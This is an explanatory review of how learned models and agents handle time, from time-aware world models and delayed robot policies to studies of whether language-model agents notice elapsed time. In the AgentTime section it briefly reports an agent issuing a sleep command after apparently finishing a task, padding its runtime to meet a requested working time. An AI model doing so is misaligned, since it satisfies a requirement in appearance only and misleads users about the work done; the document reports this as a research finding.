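A world model predicts the result of an action, so an agent can compare several actions before choosing one. These models usually learn from data with a fixed step. Nhu, Son and Lin (2025), in *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control*, instead gave the model the step length Δt, in seconds. Its internal state z advances according to

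z(t + Δt) = z(t) + d(z, a, Δt) × max(0, log₁₀ Δt + 5),

where d is a neural network. This resembles an Euler step, but with the logarithm of the step length in place of the length itself. Nhu and colleagues made this change because training failed on some tasks when they used Δt directly. Going from 2.5 to 50 milliseconds multiplies the last factor by only about 1.5, not 20, so d has to learn the rest of the time dependence from data. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee the right result for unfamiliar step lengths.

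The time-aware model was tested on nine simulated robot-arm tasks. It trained with a random step length between 1 and 50 milliseconds in each episode, while the comparison model always trained at 2.5 milliseconds. With the same number of training steps, the time-aware model did better overall, and it still opened a faucet about 90% of the time with 50-millisecond steps. In a separate test on three tasks, models trained only at a fixed step of 10 milliseconds or more never succeeded at any step length.

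These experiments show that one model can work at many familiar rates. They didn't test uneven gaps, because the step length stayed the same throughout each episode. The simulated arm also didn't keep moving while the agent planned.

Many learned predictors for control still assume a fixed sampling rate. In *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control*, Cevaal, de Jong and Lazar (2026) used Mamba to predict how a physical system would respond to commands. Mamba gave better control than an LSTM and ran faster, but their formulation uses a constant sampling period.

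### Running a policy at a new control rate

A policy is the part of an agent that chooses actions. Most robot policies output commands for fixed moments, such as every 50 milliseconds. Jia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ODE Policy*, use a differential equation for the command itself:

da/dt = f(a, s, z)

Here a is the current command, s is the robot's measured position, and z summarizes the camera images and the instruction. A solver starts from the previous command and computes a continuous path, and the program can take commands from that path at any rate.

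Jia and colleagues trained this policy at 20 commands per second, then ran it at higher rates without retraining. In simulation, it succeeded in 94.8% of attempts at 20 commands per second, 93.3% at 40 and 92.5% at 80. These differences are small and come from a single training run with ten attempts per task. At the original rate, using smaller solver steps shifted the path by at most 1 millimetre, while consecutive commands were about 10 millimetres apart. The policy therefore seems to have learned a nearly continuous motion that depends little on the solver's step size.

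The test covers only the output rate. At 20 commands per second, each plan had 8 commands and lasted 0.4 seconds. At the higher rates, a plan had 16 or 32 commands but covered the same period, so the robot did not use new camera images any more often.

*Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) reports a test in which agents learned to control simulated bodies by making decisions at irregular times, then had to make them at regular times. The table shows average scores over 12 training runs for two continuous-time methods and the standard methods they resemble.

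| Task | CT-SAC | SAC | CT-TD3 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 605 | 456 | 513 | 404 |
| Walker | 610 | 403 | 512 | 509 |
| Humanoid | 405 | 77 | 357 | 2 |
| Quadruped | 530 | 328 | 284 | 326 |

CT-SAC did best on every task, but CT-TD3 did worse than the standard methods on the quadruped. The scores also don't show whether a method did well because it learned more from irregular data or because it adapted better to the regular schedule.

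Engineers have also used liquid networks, whose time constants depend on the input, to steer cars and fly drones. Jia and colleagues point out that in continuous-time networks like these, the equation governs the hidden state and a separate output layer produces the action. A successful flight over unfamiliar terrain can show that such a network copes with new scenery, but it is little evidence of how the network handles time if the camera keeps the frame rate used in training. A test of timing would need to vary the frame rate and the delays while keeping the scenery the same. It would also need a comparison with an LSTM that receives the same measured gaps, since otherwise any advantage might come from the timestamps alone.

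### Why very short steps can prevent learning

Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, showed that deep Q-learning methods get worse as time steps get shorter, even though an agent that decides more often can correct its mistakes sooner.

These methods, known as Q-learning, estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward if the agent takes action a now and then follows its policy. V(s) is the total if it follows the policy from the start. A reward one second away counts for only a fraction γ of an immediate one. Suppose the agent holds action a for a short time δ:

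1. It collects a reward of r(s, a)δ.
2. The state changes by about F(s, a)δ, where F is its rate of change.
3. V changes by an amount proportional to δ, and so does the discount on future rewards.

Adding these together gives, for short steps,

Q(s, a) ≈ V(s) + δ A(s, a).

A is the advantage of the action per second. V doesn't depend on the action, so only the term δA distinguishes good actions from bad ones. This term vanishes as δ approaches zero. For example, steering the wrong way for half a millisecond hardly matters if the agent can correct it immediately.

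Suppose an agent earns one unit of reward per second and γ is 0.8, the value Tallec and colleagues used. V is then about 4.5. If two actions differ in advantage by one unit per second, their Q values differ by 0.05 at a step of 50 milliseconds and by 0.0005 at half a millisecond. To rank the actions at the shorter step, a neural network has to estimate Q to within about 0.01%.

The remedy is to learn V and A with separate networks and multiply A by δ only when computing Q, so A stays the same size however short the step is. Tallec and colleagues also set the advantage of the policy's own action to zero, because otherwise training could shift arbitrary amounts between V and A.

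The learning rates and the exploration method also have to change with the step length. The learning rates, which control how far each update moves the weights, must be proportional to δ. If they shrink more slowly than δ, the weights can diverge in an arbitrarily short physical time, and if they shrink faster, the weights stop moving. Many agents explore by occasionally taking a random action for one step, but at very short steps these random actions average out, so Tallec and colleagues instead used noise that persists for a certain physical time.

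They compared this method with two standard ones, DDPG and DQN, on five simulated control tasks. Step lengths ranged from 0.5 to 10 milliseconds for a pendulum and a cart with a pole, from 1 to 10 for a two-legged walker, and from 2 to 50 for two running bodies called Ant and Half-Cheetah.

- On the pendulum, the walker and Ant, the new method worked reasonably well at every step length.
- DDPG got worse at shorter steps on Ant and Half-Cheetah, and its results on the pendulum became more variable.
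- On Half-Cheetah, the new method's performance also seemed to depend on the step length.
- On the cart with a pole, the results were too noisy to interpret.

The standard methods used discount factors adjusted for the step length, so short-sightedness doesn't explain their difficulties. The new method still has to be given δ from outside, and δ stayed constant within each experiment. Tallec and colleagues add that a recurrent agent's memory must last for a reasonable physical time as the steps get shorter.

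Longer steps also let each mistake do more damage. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) compares decisions every 32 milliseconds with decisions every 128 milliseconds. More frequent decisions limit the damage but make it harder to tell which decision led to a reward. At the longer interval, the paper's proposed controller kept most of its performance, while the others lost more.

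### Acting when no input arrives

An agent that runs only when a picture arrives stops running if the robot's camera fails. Like the alarm that should sound after ten seconds of silence, it then needs something else to run it.

One solution is a timer that starts with each input and runs the agent, or a simple emergency routine, if the next input is late. The timer doesn't require a hidden state. Suppose a robot arm moves at 50 centimetres per second and by default continues with its last command. If the camera fails for one second, the arm travels half a metre without new visual information. A timer that stops the arm after 100 milliseconds limits this to 5 centimetres, plus the braking distance.

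A signal from another sensor can also trigger a step. For example, a touch sensor might trigger one as soon as the arm hits something. Alternatively, the program can run the network at a fixed rate, as with the blank inputs described earlier, and give it the age of the latest picture each time.

An agent can also plan ahead for a gap in its input. Many robot policies output a sequence of future actions, called an action chunk. Sixteen actions at 20 per second last 0.8 seconds, so the robot can keep moving through a brief camera failure. The controller times these actions with its own clock. If the failure lasts longer, the actions run out and the default behaviour takes over.

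Some agents choose how long each action should last. *Chronos Policy* (Wang, Clark and Song, 2026) mentions two earlier methods of this kind. Such an agent sets a timer, but the timer has to run outside the network. Unless a sensor can interrupt the timer, the agent can miss an unexpected event while it runs.

### What slow computation costs

Riemer and colleagues measure the cost of slow computation as regret, the reward an agent loses compared with an ideal policy that acts at every step of the environment. They divide it into three parts. Let T be the total time, m the length of an environment step, i the time between the agent's actions, and c the time needed to compute one action. In the worst case:

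- Regret from learning grows at least as fast as √(T/i).
- Regret from inaction grows in proportion to (T/i) × (i − m)/m.
- Regret from delay grows at least as fast as (T/i) × (1 − p^(c/m)), with c/m rounded up.

The number p measures how predictable the environment is. It is the probability of the likeliest next state in the least predictable situation.

For the robot that needs 200 milliseconds in a scene that changes every 50, the inaction term is 5 × 3 = 15 each second, which means the robot takes no new action in 15 of the 20 steps. More learning can't remove this loss, because it grows in proportion to time.

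The delay term depends on how predictable the scene is. If p is 0.9, then 1 − 0.9⁴ is about 0.34. If p is 1, the term is zero, because the agent could in principle predict exactly what the scene will be when its action takes effect. It would still have to learn how the scene changes and know how long its own computation takes.

Riemer and colleagues remove the inaction by running several copies of the network at staggered times. Four copies started 50 milliseconds apart can supply the robot with an action at every step. If they all started together, four actions would arrive at once and three would be wasted. Computation times can vary, so one version of the algorithm makes every copy wait for the longest time observed so far. A second version uses the average time, so it needs fewer copies but spaces the actions less evenly. In both versions, each action still depends on a picture that is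 at least 200 milliseconds old.

An experiment tested agents on Game Boy games running at 59.7 frames per second, with no button pressed by default. Agents that alternated between acting and learning acted every 5 frames with 1 million parameters, every 8 with 10 million, and every 70 (more than a second) with 100 million.

In *Pokémon Blue*, a role-playing game, the 100-million-parameter agent won battles and caught creatures faster with staggered computation. Progress per action was about the same, so the gain came from acting more often. Riemer and colleagues expected little difference for smaller networks, because the game can take up to 17 frames to respond to a button press.

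Delay does more harm in *Tetris*, because the pieces keep falling. With networks of 1 million parameters or more, agents that computed one action at a time did no better than random play. Staggered agents did much better, even with a billion-parameter network's delay of 596 frames, or about ten seconds. However, Riemer and colleagues trained small networks with the delays of larger ones, so this doesn't show that a billion-parameter network can learn the game. All the agents played far below human level, and Riemer and colleagues doubt that more skilled play would tolerate such delays.

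Results on three Atari games supported the idea that delay harms agents less when a game is predictable. In *Krull*, which is fairly predictable, agents scored above human level despite a significant delay. In *Boxing*, where the opponent moves unpredictably, delay made it very hard to reach human level.

The number of copies needed is proportional to the computation time. With a 596-frame delay, acting on every frame would take about 600 copies, each with its own processor core in their setup.

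### Robots that compute while moving

Large robot models that turn images and instructions into actions often have billions of parameters. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) cites one with 7 billion parameters that needs at least 321 milliseconds per computation, even after other researchers optimized it for speed. A robot that takes 50 commands per second needs a new one every 20 milliseconds.

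Action chunks help to fill this time, but a robot that waits for each new chunk stalls between them, as *FutureRTC* (2026) describes. It can avoid stalling by computing the next chunk while carrying out the current one. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) explains that the robot takes its actions from the current chunk until the next one is ready. The two chunks may not fit together. If the current chunk moves the arm over an obstacle and the next one moves it underneath, switching halfway produces a violent jerk.

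Black and colleagues' solution, real-time chunking, completes a new chunk much as an image program fills in the missing part of a picture. If the expected delay is four steps, the program fixes the first four actions to those the robot will carry out anyway, then generates the rest to match. It estimates the delay from how long recent computations took. With this method, a robot lit a match despite delays of more than 300 milliseconds, and it moved 20% faster than when it waited for each chunk.

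*PACT-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures that arrive during the computation. It generates several candidate chunks from the first picture. One step before the switch, it chooses the candidate that best agrees with the model's output for the newest picture. For the robot with the 200-millisecond delay, the newest picture would be the one from 150 milliseconds, so the choice would depend on information only 50 milliseconds old, although the candidates would still come from the first picture.

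Zhu and colleagues tested this method on 12 fast simulated tasks, such as throwing and balancing. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| Method | 1-step delay | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 75.1 | 71.1 | 58.7 | 48.9 |
| Real-time chunking | 89.3 | 84.8 | 75.0 | 62.2 |
| Real-time chunking learned in training | 88.5 | 86.0 | 80.0 | 72.1 |
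| PACT-VLA | 91.1 | 89.4 | 85.6 | 77.2 |

PACT-VLA did best at every delay, but its success rate still fell by 14 percentage points as the delay grew from one step to four. On three tasks with real robots, it succeeded in 82% of attempts, compared with 60% without correction.

### Timestamps for pictures and actions

Wang and colleagues' Chronos Policy is a transformer that uses the time when each sensor took its measurement and the time when the robot will carry out each action. Its attention depends on the differences between these times, so it can account for both the gap between two pictures and the delay before an action.

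In a simulated test, a robot had to pick objects off a conveyor belt moving at different speeds. With the usual timing, Chronos succeeded in 82.0% of attempts and a standard policy in 73.1%. With computation delays of up to 200 milliseconds, Chronos succeeded in 76.4% and the standard policy in 1.8%. The standard policy had no correction for late actions, so this comparison shows how harmful an ignored delay can be, but not whether Chronos is better than other remedies. When the delays were combined with large changes in sensor timing, Chronos's success rate fell to 32.7%.

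Chronos was also trained with varied sensor rates and delays. Wang and colleagues tested the timestamps and the varied training separately, on the conveyor task and on one where the robot pivots an object using vision and touch. The table gives average success rates under changed timing.

| Version | Conveyor | Pivoting |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.3% | 48.4% |
| Varied timing in training | 26.9% | 21.6% |
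| Timestamps | 48.8% | 33.3% |
| Both | 63.1% | 55.3% |

On the pivoting task, varying the timing alone or adding timestamps alone made the policy worse. Without timestamps, the network can't tell how much time a sequence of measurements covers, because the same sequence can cover different periods. A network that gets timestamps still has little chance to learn what unusual gaps mean if the timing doesn't vary.

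Chronos did better than real-time chunking in every condition of three real-robot tasks. Real-time chunking often helped with computation delays, but it doesn't account for changes in sensor timing. To handle both, Chronos relies on the surrounding program to record measurement times, estimate the next delay and discard actions whose time has passed.

### A faster loop underneath

Some corrections have to happen sooner than a neural network can make them. *Very High Frequency Interpolation for Direct Torque Control* (2025) describes a network that sets a robot's motor torques 200 times per second. On its own, the network caused too much vibration to be used on the real robot. The paper's method calculated how the network's output would change with small changes in the robot's state. A simple controller then used this linear approximation to correct the torques 40,000 times per second, or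 200 times for each output of the network.

The fast controller works because it uses new measurements between the network's outputs. A continuous-time hidden state can only predict those measurements. If the robot with the 200-millisecond delay touches the cup sooner than expected, its network may still be processing an image taken before contact. A force sensor and a small control loop running 1,000 times per second can stop the gripper within a few milliseconds.

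## Do language-model agents notice that time has passed?

A language model can detect that time has passed only if the text it receives contains a sign of it. A language-model agent, a program that runs such a model repeatedly and lets it use tools, can also check a clock. But in several studies from 2025 and 2026, models that had the correct time still gave answers that suited an earlier moment.

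### Nothing changes between tokens

Most language models are transformers, which don't have a hidden state of fixed size as an LSTM does. A transformer keeps stored numbers for every token so far and uses all of them to compute the next one:

probabilities of the next token = G(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the tokens and G contains the trained weights. A transformer also receives each token's position, but this is only a count. Token 500 has the same position whether it arrives a second or a month after token 499. The argument that gaps between inputs don't affect the state of an ordinary recurrent network therefore applies to transformers too. Models that include Mamba layers have the same limit, because those layers compute their step size from the input.

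Suppose an agent starts a data analysis. While it waits for the result, its software stores the conversation and doesn't run the model. The model receives the same tokens whether the analysis takes two seconds or nine hours, unless the output includes a time.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, call these periods of waiting the standby state and distinguish token time, measured in tokens, from wall-clock time, measured in seconds. The two are related by

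wall-clock time = number of tokens × seconds per token.

Estimating elapsed time from a token count is like converting steps to seconds in a recurrent network. It works reasonably well for a model's own output if the speed is steady and known. At 50 tokens per second, 1,000 tokens take 20 seconds, but on a busy server they might take a minute, and the tokens would look the same. The conversion is of little use for input, because a user can spend ten minutes on a five-word question or paste in a long report within a second.

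### Three tests of token time

Wang and colleagues gave six models pairs of replies of very different lengths and asked which had taken longer to generate. The models picked the right one in 67% to 92% of cases, and in 93% to 100% when they also received the token counts. When they received both the token counts and timestamps showing that the longer reply had finished faster, the two smallest models were right only 16% and 13% of the time, because they mostly kept choosing the longer text. Two models trained to reason before answering followed the timestamps and scored 94% and 99%.

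In a second experiment, the user claimed to be in a hurry. The models' answers became 5.5% to 10.6% shorter on average, depending on the set of questions, with little or no loss of accuracy. In a third experiment, an agent played a game in which it had to find a bomb on a grid before it exploded. Every token the agent generated shortened the countdown, so 500 tokens might take off 5 seconds. Two of the four models tested clearly wrote less per move as time ran out.

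Wang and colleagues conclude that language models have some awareness of passing time, but none of their tests measured whether a model could detect an actual wait. Their results show that models can connect the length of a text with its duration and can respond to a deadline. In every test, the text contained the necessary information, as reply lengths, a request to hurry or a number of seconds remaining.

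### When to check again

An agent may misjudge how much time has passed because it has no information about the time, or because it fails to use the information it has. Running the same task with and without timestamps can separate these causes. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues made this comparison in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025), using a dataset called TicToc. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent can answer either from information it looked up earlier or by checking again with a tool.

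The dataset has 76 scenarios, from facts about planets to stock prices and the monitoring of intensive-care patients. Each of its 1,864 conversations comes in three versions, with different gaps before the final question. The gaps are around 3 seconds, 3 minutes and 3 hours in fast-changing scenarios, and around 3 minutes, 3 days and 3 months in slow-changing ones. For each version, at least five people judged whether the agent should check again, and Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 cases with a clear verdict.

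The score is the average of how often a model checked again when people wanted it to and how often it answered directly when they preferred that. A model that always checks gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

Without timestamps, the three versions of a conversation are identical, so no model could tell them apart, and the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. Even with a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. Difficulty with subtracting dates doesn't explain this, because when Cheng and colleagues stated the gap outright, as in "2 minutes passed", most models did no better and a few gained up to 4 percentage points.

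Timestamps made most models check more often, both when people thought a check was necessary and when they didn't. Models also checked more often in longer conversations, even when the time gaps were similar. They may have been using the number of messages as a rough measure of how old the information was, much as a recurrent network counts steps. The Qwen3 models mentioned timestamps in their written reasoning in fewer than 4% of cases.

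A general reminder to consider elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI reasoning models from 2025, but did little for most of the others. Training on the human judgments worked much better, producing large gains in five small open models on scenarios not used in training. These models could learn to use timestamps, but their earlier training had not taught them to do so in this situation.

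### Negotiating against the clock

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) gave pairs of agents 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate a job offer, including the salary, bonus and holidays. In one condition, the agents received only the total time at the start, while in the other, every message also came with the seconds left.

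With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the agents reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they were told only the total time allowed and 32% when they were shown the time remaining. Their offers were about equally generous in both conditions, but the agents accepted them more often with the countdown. When the limit was five to nine messages instead of a number of seconds, they reached a deal in at least 98% of negotiations, so they could negotiate within a limit.

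The agents without a countdown could have estimated most of the elapsed time by counting words, but they apparently didn't do so reliably. Under their instructions, each message used up time at a speaking rate of 150 words per minute, so an average message of 93 words took about 37 seconds.

Sehgal and colleagues later told agents to estimate, before each move, how much time had passed and how much remained. The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal.

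| What the agents received | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time only | 43% | 2% | 16% |
| Total time and an instruction to track it | 56% | 36% | 14% |
| Time remaining with every message | 70% | 24% | 35% |

For GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the instruction worked better than the countdown, and so did a repeated warning, without numbers, that the deadline was approaching. The main obstacle for this model was therefore that it did not change its strategy unprompted as the deadline came closer, not that it lacked exact figures.

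The results varied widely between models, and the countdown made a statistically significant difference in only five of ten configurations. Some models were too slow for the countdown to help. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B generated about 2,500 reasoning tokens per message, so its time ran out after very few messages.

### An appointment that has passed

A user books a medical check-up for 6 May, and the assistant's notes remind them to fast and rest beforehand. On 5 June, the user returns to the same conversation and asks how to plan the evening. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on situations like this. The conversation and question stayed the same, while the date on a simulated clock changed from the day before the event to 30 or 120 days after it. The models could check the clock with a tool.

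When the question didn't mention the date, four of the models called the clock in 157 of 168 cases. The table shows what happened after the event had passed.

| Model | Consulted the clock | Treated the event as upcoming after consulting it | Gave acceptable advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28 of 28 | 0 of 21 | 18 of 20 |
| hy3 | 25 of 28 | 3 of 24 | 17 of 22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27 of 28 | 20 of 24 | 3 of 23 |
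| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 25 of 28 | 19 of 23 | 3 of 23 |

The totals differ because Su and colleagues left out answers that their automated judge could not classify. The fifth model, qwen3-vl-plus, never checked the clock after the event and treated the event as upcoming in 25 of 26 answers. Not having the date could explain its mistake, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5 made the same mistake even though they had the date.

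Su and colleagues examined 346 answers with visible reasoning from the four models that consulted the clock, including some answers for which the software supplied the date. In 342 of them, the reasoning included the fact that the event had passed, but 116 of these still ended with advice to prepare for it. In separate tests, all four models compared dates almost perfectly. The old plan in the notes, which was to rest tonight and carry on tomorrow, may have caused the error. Some models repeated it almost word for word, so that "tonight" now meant an evening in June.

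Su and colleagues then gave the models more of the solution, and compared matching answers from all five.

| Information supplied | Treated the event as upcoming before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Current date in the question | 71 of 118 | 28 of 118 |
| Result of a clock call, inserted automatically | 73 of 124 | 32 of 124 |
| Statement that the event date has passed | 73 of 123 | 0 of 123 |

The last remedy removes the error because the software compares the dates and the model only has to use the result. It left a different problem, because 102 of 189 answers contained wording associated with a completed event even though the records didn't show whether the user had gone to the appointment. Some of these answers may have been properly hedged, since the count came from a simple word search.

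A longer absence didn't make the mistake less likely. With the clock result inserted automatically, models treated the event as upcoming in 18 of 93 cases after 30 days and 30 of 93 after 120 days. All the conversations were artificial, were in Chinese, and ended with the same question, so error rates may be quite different in ordinary use.

### A hidden channel for elapsed seconds

A timestamp in the text can get lost in a long conversation, and a user can contradict it. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) tested a way to supply elapsed time without putting it in the text. They froze the weights of a 3-billion-parameter language model and trained additional weights, about 0.3% of the total.

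Their program turns the elapsed seconds τ into 31 numbers. Thirty of these are sin(τ/T) and cos(τ/T) for 15 values of T, ranging from 2 seconds to a week, and the last is ln(1 + τ). At 35 places in the network, trained weights turn the 31 numbers into two vectors, γ and β, which adjust the model's internal values h:

h′ = h + α ⊙ (γ ⊙ h + β)

The gate α starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. Training then lets elapsed time affect the computation.

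The model had to choose one of four actions, and the right choice depended on both a written description and the elapsed time. For example, if a saved web page is valid for ten minutes, the model should reuse it after five minutes but refresh it after two hours.

| Source of the time | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hidden channel, correct time | 93% |
| Hidden channel, time set to zero | 55% |
| Hidden channel, time taken from another example | 33% |
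| Timestamp in the text, with training | 99% |
| Timestamp in the text, original model | 37% |
| No time, original model | 37% |

The bottom three rows show particularly clearly that a model can have the time without using it. Adding a timestamp did not change the original model's accuracy, but training raised its accuracy with timestamps to 99%. The hidden channel also worked only because the model had been trained to use it, and an ordinary timestamp worked better with the same kind of training.

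When the hidden time was wrong, the model usually chose the action that would have been right if that time had been correct. It used the number but could not check it. It was also only 51% accurate at deciding whether a usage limit had been reset, a kind of problem it had encountered only in combination with others. A few lines of ordinary code can solve every problem in the test, and Siavoshian and colleagues recommend code for such simple decisions. They don't claim that their model keeps track of time by itself.

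### Working for exactly an hour

More recent agents can make good use of a clock, though they vary widely. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on 222 tasks, including programming, office work and research. They told each agent to work for a specified length of time, from about a minute to 60 hours, and let it check the time at any point.

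| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical error | Increase in working time when asked to work 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | Factor of 1.18 | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | Factor of 1.77 | 5.0 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | Factor of 2.86 | 1.9 times |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need, regardless of how long it was asked to work. On open-ended tasks, where there is always more to improve, its working time followed the request much more closely. The overall pattern may therefore reflect how it weighs instructions more than what it can infer about time.

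A clock also helps only if the agent checks it. In one case, Fable had 75 seconds to answer a difficult question but reasoned for ten minutes before first checking the clock. It then started counting from that moment and answered after 15 minutes. Any agent faces a separate timing problem when the world keeps changing while it computes, and access to a clock doesn't solve it.

An agent can keep to the requested time without using it well. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, the agent issued a sleep command after it had apparently finished.

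The researchers also asked the agents how long finished runs had taken. With the original records available, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. After the researchers removed timestamps and other explicit signs of time, that factor rose to 5.38. Astra's and Fable's rose to about 2.6, and in 29 of 46 cases Astra gave no number until the researchers asked again. The largest errors came from short science questions. On the other tasks, the three agents were off by factors of 1.4 to 2.0. The agents' accurate estimates had therefore depended largely on reading the time from the record, though without those signs they could still make a rough guess from the work they had done.

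Predicting how long a task will take is even harder, because the agent has no record to read. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found that models overestimated their own working time by a factor of 4 to 7, often predicting minutes for tasks that took seconds. The agents in *AgentTime* came closer, but most of their forecasts were also too high. Astra's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9, even though it followed requested times to within a factor of 1.18. An agent can keep to a time limit by checking the clock, even if it can't predict how long it needs.

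Timing is also difficult when other things happen while an agent works. *Words to World* (2026) describes tests in a simulated home that keeps changing while the agent observes and reasons. On 15 tasks with timing requirements, an agent based on Claude Opus 5 met every requirement in 10, and agents based on Astra and Sol each did so in 8. The agents had to make sure their actions took effect in time, not just schedule them for the right moment.

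### Silence as input

Some newer systems process input continuously instead of waiting for a complete message. Full-duplex speech models, for example, listen and speak at the same time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models*, from May 2026, describes a model that repeatedly takes in 200 milliseconds of sound, video or text and generates 200 milliseconds of output, which may be silence. The user's silence also stays in the model's context, the stored input and output it uses to compute what comes next.

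This gives the model clock-driven input, which the company calls "a direct sense of elapsed time". If a user asks for a reminder to breathe every four seconds, the model can in principle speak once every 20 slices. Like blank inputs to a recurrent network, the slices give the model something to count and keep it running during the silence.

Thinking Machines Lab's TimeSpeak test uses requests like the breathing reminder and counts a response as correct only if both its content and its timing are right. The lab reports that existing commercial models can't meaningfully perform such tasks, but it designed TimeSpeak to demonstrate this kind of ability.

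Other systems divide up time in similar ways. In *CharDuplex* (2026), the user's speech and the model's response are two streams that advance together. While the model listens, it fills its own stream with padding tokens, which stand for no words. *DuplexCascade* (2026) compares time slices of 0.3 to 1.8 seconds. With 1.2-second slices, the model was best at judging when to speak, but longer slices also delayed its replies, so the final design uses 0.6 seconds.

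A model that receives steady input still has to learn to count it. *Game-Time* (Chang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested five speech systems with instructions such as staying silent for a certain number of seconds before answering. The systems could, to some extent, speak faster or slower on request, but they failed to stay silent for a set time. One of them, Moshi, processes the user's speech and its own in parallel. It also had trouble with simple instructions that didn't involve timing, so its failure to stay silent may not be due to a problem with time.

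Full-duplex models have since reached ordinary users. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to* that ChatGPT's new voice mode, released in July 2026, acknowledges users while they are still speaking. In September, OpenAI announced in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* that other developers could use GPT-Live-1, a model from ChatGPT that listens and speaks at the same time.

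Measuring time by slices takes more storage as a conversation gets longer. An hour adds 18,000 slices of 200 milliseconds to what the model has to store. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that very long sessions still need careful management. According to *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026), such models can become less reliable at processing their histories as those histories grow, which can affect whether and when they respond. If the software deletes old slices to save space, it also deletes part of the record of elapsed time.

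The count also covers only time when slices are arriving. If a user closes the app overnight and later resumes the session, the model does not register those hours unless the software supplies the time. Similarly, a network that steps once per second does not register time that passes while the laptop running it is asleep.
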